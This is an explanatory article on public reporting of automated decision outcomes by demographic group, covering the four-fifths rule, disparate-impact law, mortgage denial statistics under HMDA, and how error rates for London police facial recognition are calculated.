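# Public reporting of AI decision outcomes by group

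## What it means to publish decision outcomes by group

Public reporting of AI decision outcomes by group means publishing how decisions made or shaped by software turn out for different groups of people. A lender might report how often it refuses Black and white applicants, or a police force might report how often its cameras flag the wrong person in each ethnic group. Such statistics are older than AI, but they have become more appealing as organisations hand more decisions to systems that outsiders cannot inspect, because anyone can count results without understanding how the software reached them.

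Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an automated screening tool advances 50 men and 40 women to an interview.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.50/0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, here the men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues work through the same numbers in *Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 paper about New York City's law on hiring tools.

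A decision outcome is the result a person received, such as being approved, denied, shortlisted or flagged. It does not include what happened afterwards, such as whether a new employee did the job well. Disaggregated reporting means publishing outcomes separately for each group. If an employer published only that it advanced 90 of 200 applicants overall, or 45%, readers could not tell that men and women had fared differently.

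### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, adopted with other departments in 1978. The ratio for women in the table is exactly 0.8, so it is not below the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below it.

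The four-fifths rule is a poor test of discrimination because one applicant can change the result, and the regulators never meant it as one. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, describes the rule as "not intended as a legal definition" and as a way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. Two of its examples show how the rule can mislead in opposite directions. In the first, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, and their ratio of 0.67 is below the 0.8 threshold, but four selections are too few to support a conclusion. In the second, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94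 is above the threshold, even though the policy rejects Hispanic applicants at 2.5 times the rate of non-Hispanic white applicants. If those percentages came from large national statistics, the agencies would still find adverse impact.

The impact ratio also doesn't reflect how many people it is based on. Suppose the tool in the opening table were equally likely to advance men and women. With 100 applicants in each group, the usual test for comparing two proportions implies that a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, would turn up by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 in each group, it would turn up less than once in 100,000 times. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. Courts therefore often look at statistical significance, as the EEOC pointed out to employers in *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on algorithmic hiring tools. But in a small firm, even a large, real difference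 will often fail a significance test, which is why the agencies did not rely on these tests in 1978.

The ratio also depends on who applied. The regulation (EEOC, 2024) accounts for employers who have discouraged women or minorities from applying, and whose ratio among the remaining applicants may look acceptable. It also accounts for special drives to recruit more widely, which can lower the ratio by bringing in an unusual pool of candidates.

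### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever the reason for it, so even a large, reliable gap does not show what caused it. The 0.8 in the table would be the same if the women had less relevant experience on average, if the tool marked down career breaks, or if somebody had set it up to prefer men.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that a difference in outcomes between groups might reflect. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that European law has close counterparts in direct and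 indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination requires no intent, but an organisation can defend a practice by giving an objective and reasonable justification for it.

The leading American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job, and both kept out Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that these requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even without proof of discriminatory intent. Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps. The complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing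 that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first of those steps, and it is not enough to decide even that one, because a ratio for a whole hiring process does not identify the practice that caused the gap. An employer may have a good justification for a ratio of 0.6. Rejecting a particular woman because she is a woman is disparate treatment even if the employer's overall ratio is 1.0.

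The future of the disparate-impact doctrine is in dispute. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, which pressures employers to consider race. The opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders responded that the Supreme Court has enforced both Title VII prohibitions for years without finding a conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by a single justice. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave January 2027 as the projected effective date, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported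 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's rule of thumb, but private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce the statute. The ratio does not depend on the Guidelines, and New York City requires employers to publish it without setting a threshold.

### How outcome reporting differs from other disclosures

Organisations publish, or promise to publish, several other things about their AI systems, and people often run them together with outcome figures.

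A developer runs a pre-release bias test on prepared data, perhaps pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The test can catch a fault before it affects any applicants and can isolate its cause, which outcome figures rarely do. But it doesn't cover what happens if the employer who buys the tool sets a different cut-off, attracts different applicants, or lets recruiters overrule the software.

Model documentation describes how a developer built a system, on what data and for what use. It can be accurate without revealing bias in the system's decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program in the 1980s to select students. The program was trained on earlier decisions by the school's staff, who had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and it reproduced that bias. Documentation recording that the program agreed closely with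 experienced selectors would have been correct and reassuring, but admission rates by group would have been more useful for detecting the bias.

In an impact assessment, an organisation predicts who might be harmed and states what it intends to do about it. Outcome figures come later and can show that the prediction was wrong.

Publishing outcomes by group is different from explaining to one applicant why she got her result. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that a customer refused a loan through a bank's website cannot see whether the system also refuses a disproportionate share of women. A better explanation of her own refusal would not show her this, because every refused woman could receive a truthful letter citing low income while the income threshold excludes women at twice the rate of men. A table of rates, in turn, cannot show her why the bank refused her.

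### The main regimes

Reporting of decision outcomes has grown up separately in different fields, under rules with little in common.

- Mortgages: the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) makes lenders report applications and their outcomes, along with the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.
- Police facial recognition: London's Metropolitan Police publishes the results of its live deployments, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist.
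- Hiring: New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit.
- Health insurance: US federal rules make many insurers publish how often they approve and deny requests for prior authorisation, the permission that some treatments need in advance.
- Hospitals: New York State publishes report cards on deaths after heart surgery, with an adjustment for how ill each hospital's patients were.
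- Online platforms: the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how much content they remove or restrict, and how accurate their automated moderation is.
- AI labs: some developers publish counts of the accounts they ban for misuse.

Several of these do not break their figures down by race or sex, but they are included because they faced the same difficulties, in some cases decades earlier.

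### What a reporting rule has to settle

Whoever writes a reporting rule for AI tools must first decide who reports, and the choice is often between the vendor and the customer. In hiring, the employer makes the decisions but may have too few applicants to calculate a stable selection rate for each group, whereas the vendor may hold data from hundreds of employers. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC took the view that an employer can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if an outside vendor designed it. This gives employers a reason to ask for the vendor's figures but does not require anyone to publish them.

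The rule must also define which decisions count as AI decisions. Few are purely automatic. A bank employee may decide on a loan after looking at a computed score, and people tend to follow such recommendations, either because the software seems infallible or because it relieves them of responsibility. If the definition covers only fully automatic decisions, an organisation can avoid reporting by keeping a person nominally in charge. A rule can avoid this problem by not defining AI. HMDA covers mortgage applications whatever method the lender used, and the Uniform Guidelines cover any procedure used as a basis for an employment decision, from an interview to an algorithm. However, the resulting figures cannot separate the software's contribution from that of the staff.

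The choice of groups can reveal or hide a gap. If a tool advances 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women, then men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. Every impact ratio by sex or by race is 1.0, but white women and Black men each have a ratio of 0.67 against the other two groups. The older EEOC questions and answers said there was generally no need to compare such subgroups, because a procedure without adverse impact by race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of them. By 2023 the agency's guidance expressly included combinations such as Asian women.

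The result also depends on which rate is compared. In the opening table, women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's, and their rejection rate is 1.2 times the men's (60% and 50%). Both ratios are correct, but they can leave very different impressions when most people get the favourable outcome, as in the arrest-record example. Some tools only rank or score applicants and reject nobody, so a rule needs a substitute rate, such as the share of each group that scores above the median.

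Public reports can contain individual records or only totals. With individual records, outsiders can calculate the rates they choose and compare similar applicants, but they can also more easily work out who a record describes. Totals protect privacy better and are easier to read, but they limit in advance which questions outsiders can use them to answer.

Rules also differ on who may see the figures. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers are to keep records of impact by race and sex and have them available for inspection, but they have no duty to publish them. Employers can also be required to file data with a regulator. Since 1966, larger American employers have sent the EEOC a yearly count of their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the agency voted in July 2026 to propose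 ending this requirement. The forms contain nothing about applicants or rejections, so they can't be used to calculate a selection rate. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue against treating disclosure as all or nothing, because the people a system judges, the wider public and the organisation's competitors want different information and would use it differently. A law can give each group a different amount.

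### The case for publication

The argument for making outcome figures public rests on four premises.

1. The figures are complete and true. They cover the decisions they appear to cover, the organisation knows which group each person belongs to, and nobody has picked the data to flatter the result.

2. A gap signals something worth investigating. This is weaker than a claim that a gap proves discrimination, and easier to defend. Cofone and Strandburg would have strong disparities set off a duty to explain and disclose more, which the organisation could rebut. The premise still fails if most gaps have innocent causes, or if a harmful practice leaves no gap in the published rate.

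3. Someone able to act sees it. A rejected applicant who reads the table may have no legal claim and no money for a lawyer. A regulator with the power to investigate may never open the file.

4. The response improves decisions and not only figures. In its 2023 guidance the EEOC observed that developing an algorithm may produce several versions of comparable effectiveness, so that an employer could choose the one with the smaller disparity and lose little. The city of New Haven found a worse way out. White firefighters had outscored the others in a promotion exam, and the city, fearing a disparate-impact claim, threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that, without strong evidence that it would have been liable, the city had itself committed disparate treatment.

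The premises depend on one another. Accurate figures change nothing if no one reads them, and a vigorous response to false figures may do harm. The following sections test these premises, each on one main case, starting with mortgages.

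## What gaps in mortgage denials can and cannot prove

Mortgage lending has provided the longest test of whether a gap in outcomes signals something worth investigating. American lenders have released application records by race since the early 1990s, and economists have argued ever since about how much of the gap in denials comes from discrimination by lenders. The raw gap for Black applicants is several times as large as the 2 to 3 percentage points that remain unexplained in recent estimates that account for credit scores.

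### From neighbourhood totals to application records

Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975 out of concern about redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods because of the race of their residents. At first lenders disclosed only how much they lent in each area. The totals could show that a bank made few loans in a Black neighbourhood, but not whether it had refused applicants there or received no applications. Amendments in 1989 required lenders to record the outcome of each application and the applicant's race, sex and income, so anyone could calculate a denial rate for each group.

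The records still lacked most of the information lenders use to decide. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 expanded them and made a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), responsible for the rules. Most of the new fields took effect in January 2018. They include the applicant's credit score, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments), the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and the lender's reasons for a denial. Lenders must also report the recommendation of any automated underwriting system, software that scores a loan's risk and recommends whether to accept it. The public version leaves out credit scores and some other fields to protect applicants' privacy.

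Few reporting regimes cover their field as completely as the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The CFPB's *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023) estimated that HMDA data include 93% to 97% of ordinary first mortgages made from 2015 to 2019.

### The latest denial rates

The newest records, for 2025, include filings from 4,782 institutions. The FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators, announced their publication in June 2026, but the announcement gave no denial rates by race. García and Garriga (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, calculated those rates up to 2024 in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*. They counted applications for first mortgages on homes the buyers meant to live in, leaving out those that the buyer withdrew or that ended in an offer the buyer declined. The most recent regulator's breakdown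 cited here, the CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*, covers a narrower set of loans.

| Group | Denial rate, 2024 (García and Garriga) | Denial rate, 2023 (García and Garriga) | Denial rate, 2023 (CFPB, conventional loans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.2% | 28.0% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 21.0% | 21.9% | 12.0% (Hispanic white) |
| White | 12.1% | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Asian | 10.1% | 10.7% | 9.0% |

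The two sets of figures for 2023 differ because the CFPB counted only conventional loans, which no government agency insures or guarantees, on houses built on site. Whether the CFPB's narrower set looks more or less equal than the broader one depends on the measure. The gap between Black and white applicants' denial rates is smaller in the narrower set, at 10.8 percentage points compared with 15.2, but the ratio is larger, with Black applicants denied at 2.9 times the white rate compared with 2.2 times.

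The gap looks smaller as an impact ratio than in either of the other figures. In 2024 lenders approved 72.8% of the Black applicants in García and Garriga's sample and 89.9% of the Asian applicants, the highest rate of the four groups. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an impact ratio of 0.81, which would narrowly pass the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to lending.

Gaps can also widen without any lender changing how it treats anyone. García and Garriga give the example of a household that earns $6,000 a month, pays $500 a month on existing debt, and wants to borrow $400,000. Its debt-to-income ratio is 36.4% at an interest rate of 3% and 52.7% at 7%. Denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points once the ratio passes 50%, so higher interest rates make some households much more likely to be denied. As rates rose between 2021 and 2023, denials increased by 2.8 percentage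 points for white applicants and 5.1 for Black applicants. A group with more members close to the 50% limit would see a larger increase even if every lender applied the limit identically.

### How the gap shrinks with better data

Suppose a lender refuses 5% of applicants with high credit scores and 25% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 white applicants have high scores, the lender refuses four of those 80 and five of the other 20, or 9% overall. If 40 of 100 Black applicants have high scores, it refuses two of those 40 and 15 of the other 60, or 17% overall. The overall refusal rates differ by eight percentage points, even though Black and white applicants in the same score band are refused at the same rate.

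Economists make this kind of comparison with a regression, which estimates the gap between applicants whose recorded characteristics are alike. The result depends heavily on which characteristics the data include. With the public records, García and Garriga could compare applicants with similar finances at the same lender, but not applicants with similar credit scores. In that comparison, the gap between Black and white applicants fell from about 15 points to 7.8. They write in one passage that the recorded characteristics explain at most 41% of the gap, and in another at most 30%. They expect that unrecorded creditworthiness accounts for some of the rest.

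Lenders have long objected that studies by outsiders lack the details needed to identify bias. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* describes how banks and credit unions dismissed work on pre-2018 records for this reason. The objection still applies to studies that use the public file, which omits credit scores.

In the early 1990s, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston got around the problem by obtaining the details from lenders. Munnell and colleagues (1996) controlled for information from applicants' credit reports and the lenders' own worksheets. They still found that lenders were about 8 percentage points more likely to refuse Black and Hispanic applicants than comparable white ones, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). Their finding became the leading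 evidence that discrimination played a major part in mortgage decisions.

Bhutta and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, set out to produce a modern equivalent. They used the confidential HMDA records for 2018 and 2019, which included credit scores and software recommendations. They started with nearly 15 million applications and kept the nearly 9 million that were for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans and had been run through one of three automated systems. Two of the systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small deposits.

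Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points using unrounded figures. Among applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. Bhutta and colleagues also compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, and accounted for differences between lenders, counties and months. The remaining gap with white applicants was 2 points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and 1 for Hispanic applicants.

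| Study | Applications | What the controls included | Remaining gap from white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues | Boston, early 1990s | Credit reports and lenders' worksheets | About 8 points (Black and Hispanic) |
| García and Garriga | Public records, 2018–2024 | Finances and lender, but no credit scores | 7.8 points (Black) |
| Ky and Lim | Confidential records, 2018–2020 | Credit scores, debts and loan size relative to value | 2.9 points (Black) |
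| Bhutta and colleagues | Confidential records, 2018–2019 | Credit scores, finances, lender and software recommendation | 2 points (Black) |

Ky and Lim (2022), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, looked only at conventional home purchase loans, which may be one reason their estimate is higher. The match between Munnell and colleagues' result and García and Garriga's, both near 8 points, is a coincidence. Only Munnell and colleagues knew the applicants' credit histories, so the match doesn't show that nothing has changed since the 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall since then to better compliance with fair lending law.

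The software cannot consider race or neighbourhood, but if lenders had followed its recommendations in every case, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points, roughly what it was when people made the final decision. The software uses credit history, and Black applicants' credit scores were more than 40 points lower on average. Removing race from the model's inputs therefore had almost no effect on the gap that a public report would show. Staff also contributed to the gap. With the recorded risks held equal, lenders more often overruled a favourable recommendation when the applicant belonged to a minority, and more often overruled an unfavourable one when the applicant was white.

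### Whether the last two points are discrimination

Bhutta and colleagues think that even 2 points overstates disparate treatment, and they offer two main pieces of evidence. First, when they applied the same controls to the software's recommendations, Black applicants were still 1.5 points less likely to get a favourable one. The software does not know applicants' race, so the difference must come from risks that it considers and HMDA omits, such as an applicant's cash reserves. These risks explain little of the denial gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the unexplained gap in recommendations was close to zero.

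They also compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring each one's strictness by how readily it refused white applicants with a given set of recorded risks. If minority applicants are weaker in ways the data do not record, stricter lenders will catch more of those weaknesses and have larger unexplained gaps. Stricter lenders did have larger gaps, and the gap was near zero at the least strict lenders. The strict lenders' loans also performed better than their recorded risks would predict, which suggests that their extra demands had a purpose.

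The comparison is good evidence of hidden risk factors, but it does not rule out bias. A lender with more requirements gives its staff more grounds for refusal, which they could apply unevenly. The unexplained gap was at least 4 points at ten or more of the 100 lenders, although some of that spread may be chance. Bhutta and colleagues also looked for larger gaps where they would expect more discrimination, such as places with more racial hostility or less competition between lenders, but found no clear pattern.

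Giacoletti and colleagues (2023), whose work Bhutta and colleagues discuss, found a 7-point gap without controlling for credit scores and attributed at least half of it to disparate treatment. They based this on how the timing of loan closings varies by race within each month. Applicants' finances have no obvious reason to change with the time of month, so a gap that does suggests that lenders are treating applicants differently. Half of 7 points is more than the entire gap Bhutta and colleagues left unexplained, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

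Even the smaller estimate, a gap of 2 percentage points, would matter to a lot of people. The 2024 records contain about 300,000 completed applications from Black home buyers. If that gap still held and all of it were discrimination, lenders would have wrongly refused about 6,000 of those applications that year.

### What to control for

The usual argument for adding controls is that omitting one can make a fair lender appear to discriminate. In *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) give the example of a lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy. If bankruptcies are more common among minority applicants, an analysis that omits them will find a racial gap that the lender's policy fully explains. The three work at Cornerstone Research, which supplies economic analysis for lawsuits. They examined ten randomly chosen large lenders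 and found that the public records never explained more than 56% of the variation in decisions. The confidential records that Bhutta and colleagues used explained 39.8%.

Those percentages do not by themselves discredit an estimate of the racial gap, because unexplained variation distorts the estimate only if its causes affect the groups unequally. If a lender refused one in ten applicants because its staff lost their files at random, a statistical model would predict its decisions badly but could still measure the gap correctly. The bankruptcy example is a problem because bankruptcy is relevant to the decision and, by assumption, more common in one group. A critic who wants to dismiss a gap should name such a factor and give some reason to think it is large enough to explain it.

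The case against adding controls is that discrimination can affect the controls themselves. If an employer passes over a Black worker because of her race, she may miss credit card payments, which lowers her credit score. A study that compares her only with white applicants who have equally low scores will correctly find that the lender treated her the same as them. But controlling for credit score removes the effect of the employer's discrimination from the result, so a reader who sees no gap may think that race had no effect on her chances of getting a loan. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to what mortgage lenders add to earlier harms.

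Lenders can also influence the control variables directly. If a loan officer helps white applicants document a bonus or a second job but doesn't help Black applicants, the Black applicants' debts look larger relative to their income. In the regression, the effect of this unequal help then appears as a difference in the applicants' finances. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this using a survey of people who had obtained mortgages. Minority buyers were no more likely than white buyers to report an income higher than the one in the lender's records, but the survey could not include anyone who failed to get a loan.

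Controls cause a different problem for disparate impact, where the dispute is over the neutral rule itself. In the EEOC's example of the employer who rejected everyone with an arrest record, a regression that controlled for arrest records would find no gap, even if the policy was unjustified. Bhutta and colleagues raise a similar question about lenders who set stricter standards than the software. Those standards can hurt minority applicants more even if the lender applies them evenly. The researchers suggest that such standards are hard to justify where the government carries most of the risk of default.

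The right controls depend on the question. To find out whether a lender treats similar applicants differently, researchers should control for everything that it legitimately considered. To find out whether one of its rules does unjustified harm, they have to leave that rule out of the controls and test separately whether it predicts losses. The raw gap, with no controls, is the relevant figure for who can buy a home.

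### Why default rates do not settle it

Some economists have tried to avoid the argument over controls by looking at defaults after approval. If a lender demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants who only just qualify should default less often than the white applicants who only just qualify. If these two groups default equally often, the lender seems to have held them to the same standard.

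The test concerns applicants at the margin, but researchers usually have only the average default rate of everyone who got a loan. That average can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender that predicts the risk of default perfectly.

| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 200 |
| 6% | 200 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 300 |

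The lender discriminates by accepting white applicants with a 10% risk of default but refusing the 300 Black applicants with the same risk. It lends to all the white applicants, but only to Black applicants with a risk of 6% or less. Among its white borrowers, 14 + 12 + 10 = 36 of 1,000 default, or 3.6%. Among its Black borrowers, 4 + 30 = 34 of 700 default, or 4.9%. The average for Black borrowers is higher only because fewer of them are in the safest category. A researcher who compared these averages might wrongly conclude that the lender had been more lenient with Black applicants.

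If the lender had treated everyone alike, 64 of the 1,000 Black borrowers, or 6.4%, would have defaulted. So average default rates differ with or without discrimination, and in this example the difference is larger without it.

Even comparing default rates among borrowers who barely qualified has weaknesses. Lenders care about profit, and default is a poor guide to profit when the government guarantees the loan or when some groups repay early more often than others. The test also misses lenders who use race to predict risk. If Black applicants defaulted slightly more often than white applicants with identical paperwork, a lender could demand better paperwork from Black applicants until the default rates among those who barely qualified were equal. The lender would pass the test but break the law, which forbids treating people differently by race even when it is profitable.

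Another problem is that nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. In the example, 270 of the 300 refused Black applicants would have kept up their payments. But a researcher who knew only what happened to the 700 borrowers could not tell whether all, some or none of the other 300 would have defaulted. From that data, the default rate for all 1,000 Black applicants could be anywhere from 3.4% to 33.4%.

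Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine how the lack of repayment data for refused applicants affects assessments of decision software. Accuracy measured only on people who got loans may overstate how well the software works, and a search for a less discriminatory alternative may reach the wrong answer. One remedy is to give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants, on the assumption that refused and accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics would have repaid equally often. That assumption fails if underwriters refused people because of something absent from the data, which is the same problem that puts the denial regressions in doubt.

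Liu and colleagues also work out what researchers can know without the assumption. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are. In some cases they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, regardless of how the refused applicants would have behaved. This would be useful in a dispute over whether a lender had a better option. The work is still a preliminary draft and does not include a practical application to mortgages.

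### What people have used the data for

Regulators are the main users, and they treat a gap as a reason to investigate. The CFPB states that they generally do not rely on HMDA data alone to decide whether a lender has broken fair lending law. Examiners use the statistics to choose where to look, then read a sample of loan files to find out what help each applicant received and why the lender refused some of them. The CFPB's review found the newer HMDA fields valuable at this stage, and also for estimating compensation for borrowers a lender had harmed. Public officials use the same records to direct housing investment to areas that lenders neglect.

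Private plaintiffs have had a harder time. In 2022 Bloomberg used the public records to report that Wells Fargo approved a smaller share of Black homeowners than of white ones for refinancing (replacing a mortgage with a new one). A class action in California followed. In August 2025, as Chernin and colleagues recount, the court refused to let the case proceed on behalf of all the applicants together. The plaintiffs had focused on the difference in denial rates and had not presented evidence common to the whole class that the bank caused it. The public records were enough to start a case against a large bank, but they could not establish what caused the gap.

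### What the denial rate leaves out

A denial rate describes only people who apply. Before a formal application, a loan officer or a website often quickly checks the customer's credit score and stated income, and someone who does badly may not apply. If lenders would refuse 27 of 100 people, and ten of those 27 give up before applying, the denial rate falls from 27% to 19%, even though no more people get loans.

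Evidence on whether lenders discourage minority customers more than others is mixed. Earlier studies of the stages before an application found differences in treatment, but Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign of them in a separate national mortgage database. Fear of refusal alone may keep people from applying. In a 2019 government survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as white respondents to fear that a lender would turn them down. Housing costs also reduce the number of applicants. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for lending in poorer communities, argues (2026) that buyers who know they can't afford current prices are increasingly absent from the data, so the remaining applicants are richer.

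Many applications end without either a loan or a denial. In García and Garriga's 2024 sample, applicants withdrew about 674,000 applications, more than the 526,000 that lenders denied. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) covers 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application, after controlling for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. This gap could reflect differences in how much help applicants got. Bhutta and colleagues found that minority borrowers who obtained a mortgage received worse service, such as fewer on-time closings. A lender that let applications lapse instead of denying them would have a lower denial rate, even though the same applicants would go without loans.

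The records have smaller defects too. They count applications, not people, so if one bank refuses a buyer and another accepts, the buyer appears as both a denial and a loan. About 15% of the applications that García and Garriga used had no valid entry for race or ethnicity, and the rest are useful only if lenders recorded that information honestly.

### HMDA and small-business lending in late 2026

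HMDA remains in force, with exemptions for small lenders. For 2026, banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less do not have to report. Lenders are also exempt if they make fewer than 25 ordinary mortgages a year. The CFPB raised that threshold to 100 in 2020, but a federal court struck down the increase in 2022. Since 2018, many smaller lenders that do report have been able to omit the newer fields, including credit scores. In 2023, 2,054 of the 5,113 reporting institutions used this partial exemption, but they accounted for only about 2% of the records. The omissions therefore hardly affect national figures, though they make it harder to examine a local bank.

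The CFPB was also reviewing mortgage rules other than Regulation C, which governs HMDA reporting. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), an executive order directed the Bureau to consider changing the regulations on loan disclosures and on settlement, the process of completing a purchase. Comments were due by August 10.

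The CFPB has cut back a parallel scheme for small businesses before it started. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to report applications for business credit, including whether the owners are women or minorities. The CFPB issued a broad rule in 2023 and replaced it on May 1, 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026), the rule now covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100. It also counts a business as small only if its revenue is $1 million or less, down from $5 million.

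The new rule drops several fields that would have helped explain a gap. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* notes that lenders will not have to report their reasons for denial, their prices or detailed racial categories. As with the older mortgage records, researchers will be able to measure a difference in denials but say little about its source. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB defended starting small by comparing the scheme with the development of HMDA, and concluded that the 2023 rule's broad coverage would not have served the scheme's long-term success. Mortgage lenders began reporting credit scores 43 years after HMDA was enacted. Small-business lenders must start collecting data in January 2028 and will first file it in 2029, 19 years after Congress asked for it.

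## Choosing the rate and the comparison in police facial recognition

Mortgage lenders record who applied, but a police force that scans faces in the street doesn't know who most of those people are. It can count its errors but can't easily estimate how many to expect in each group. In the year to September 2025, the cameras of London's Metropolitan Police picked out the wrong person ten times, and eight of those times the person was Black. The force presented the ten errors as proof of accuracy, while campaigners pointed to the eight as a sign of racial injustice. To judge these claims, a reader has to choose what number to divide the errors by and what to compare the Black share of them with.

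### How the cameras produce an alert

Live facial recognition compares people who pass a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, describes how it works in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. The software turns each passing face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and scores its similarity to the template of each person on the watchlist. If a score is above a threshold the police have set, an officer nearby receives an alert, looks at the match and decides whether to speak to the person.

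With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people on the watchlist but also mistakes more strangers for them. The Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A longer watchlist also makes false matches more likely, because each extra photograph is another that a stranger could be wrongly matched to.

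An alert can be correct without leading to an arrest. Watchlists include people subject to court orders, such as sex offenders whose conditions officers want to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

The force's first annual report on the technology recorded 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. Dividing the false alerts by the number of faces gives a very different error rate from dividing them by the number of alerts.

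| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per face | 10/3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 | How likely is the system to flag a passer-by wrongly? |
| Per alert | 10/2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 | How likely is an alert to be wrong? |

The first rate matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, and the second to an officer who has just received an alert and the person that officer is about to stop. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the report, gave only the rate per face.

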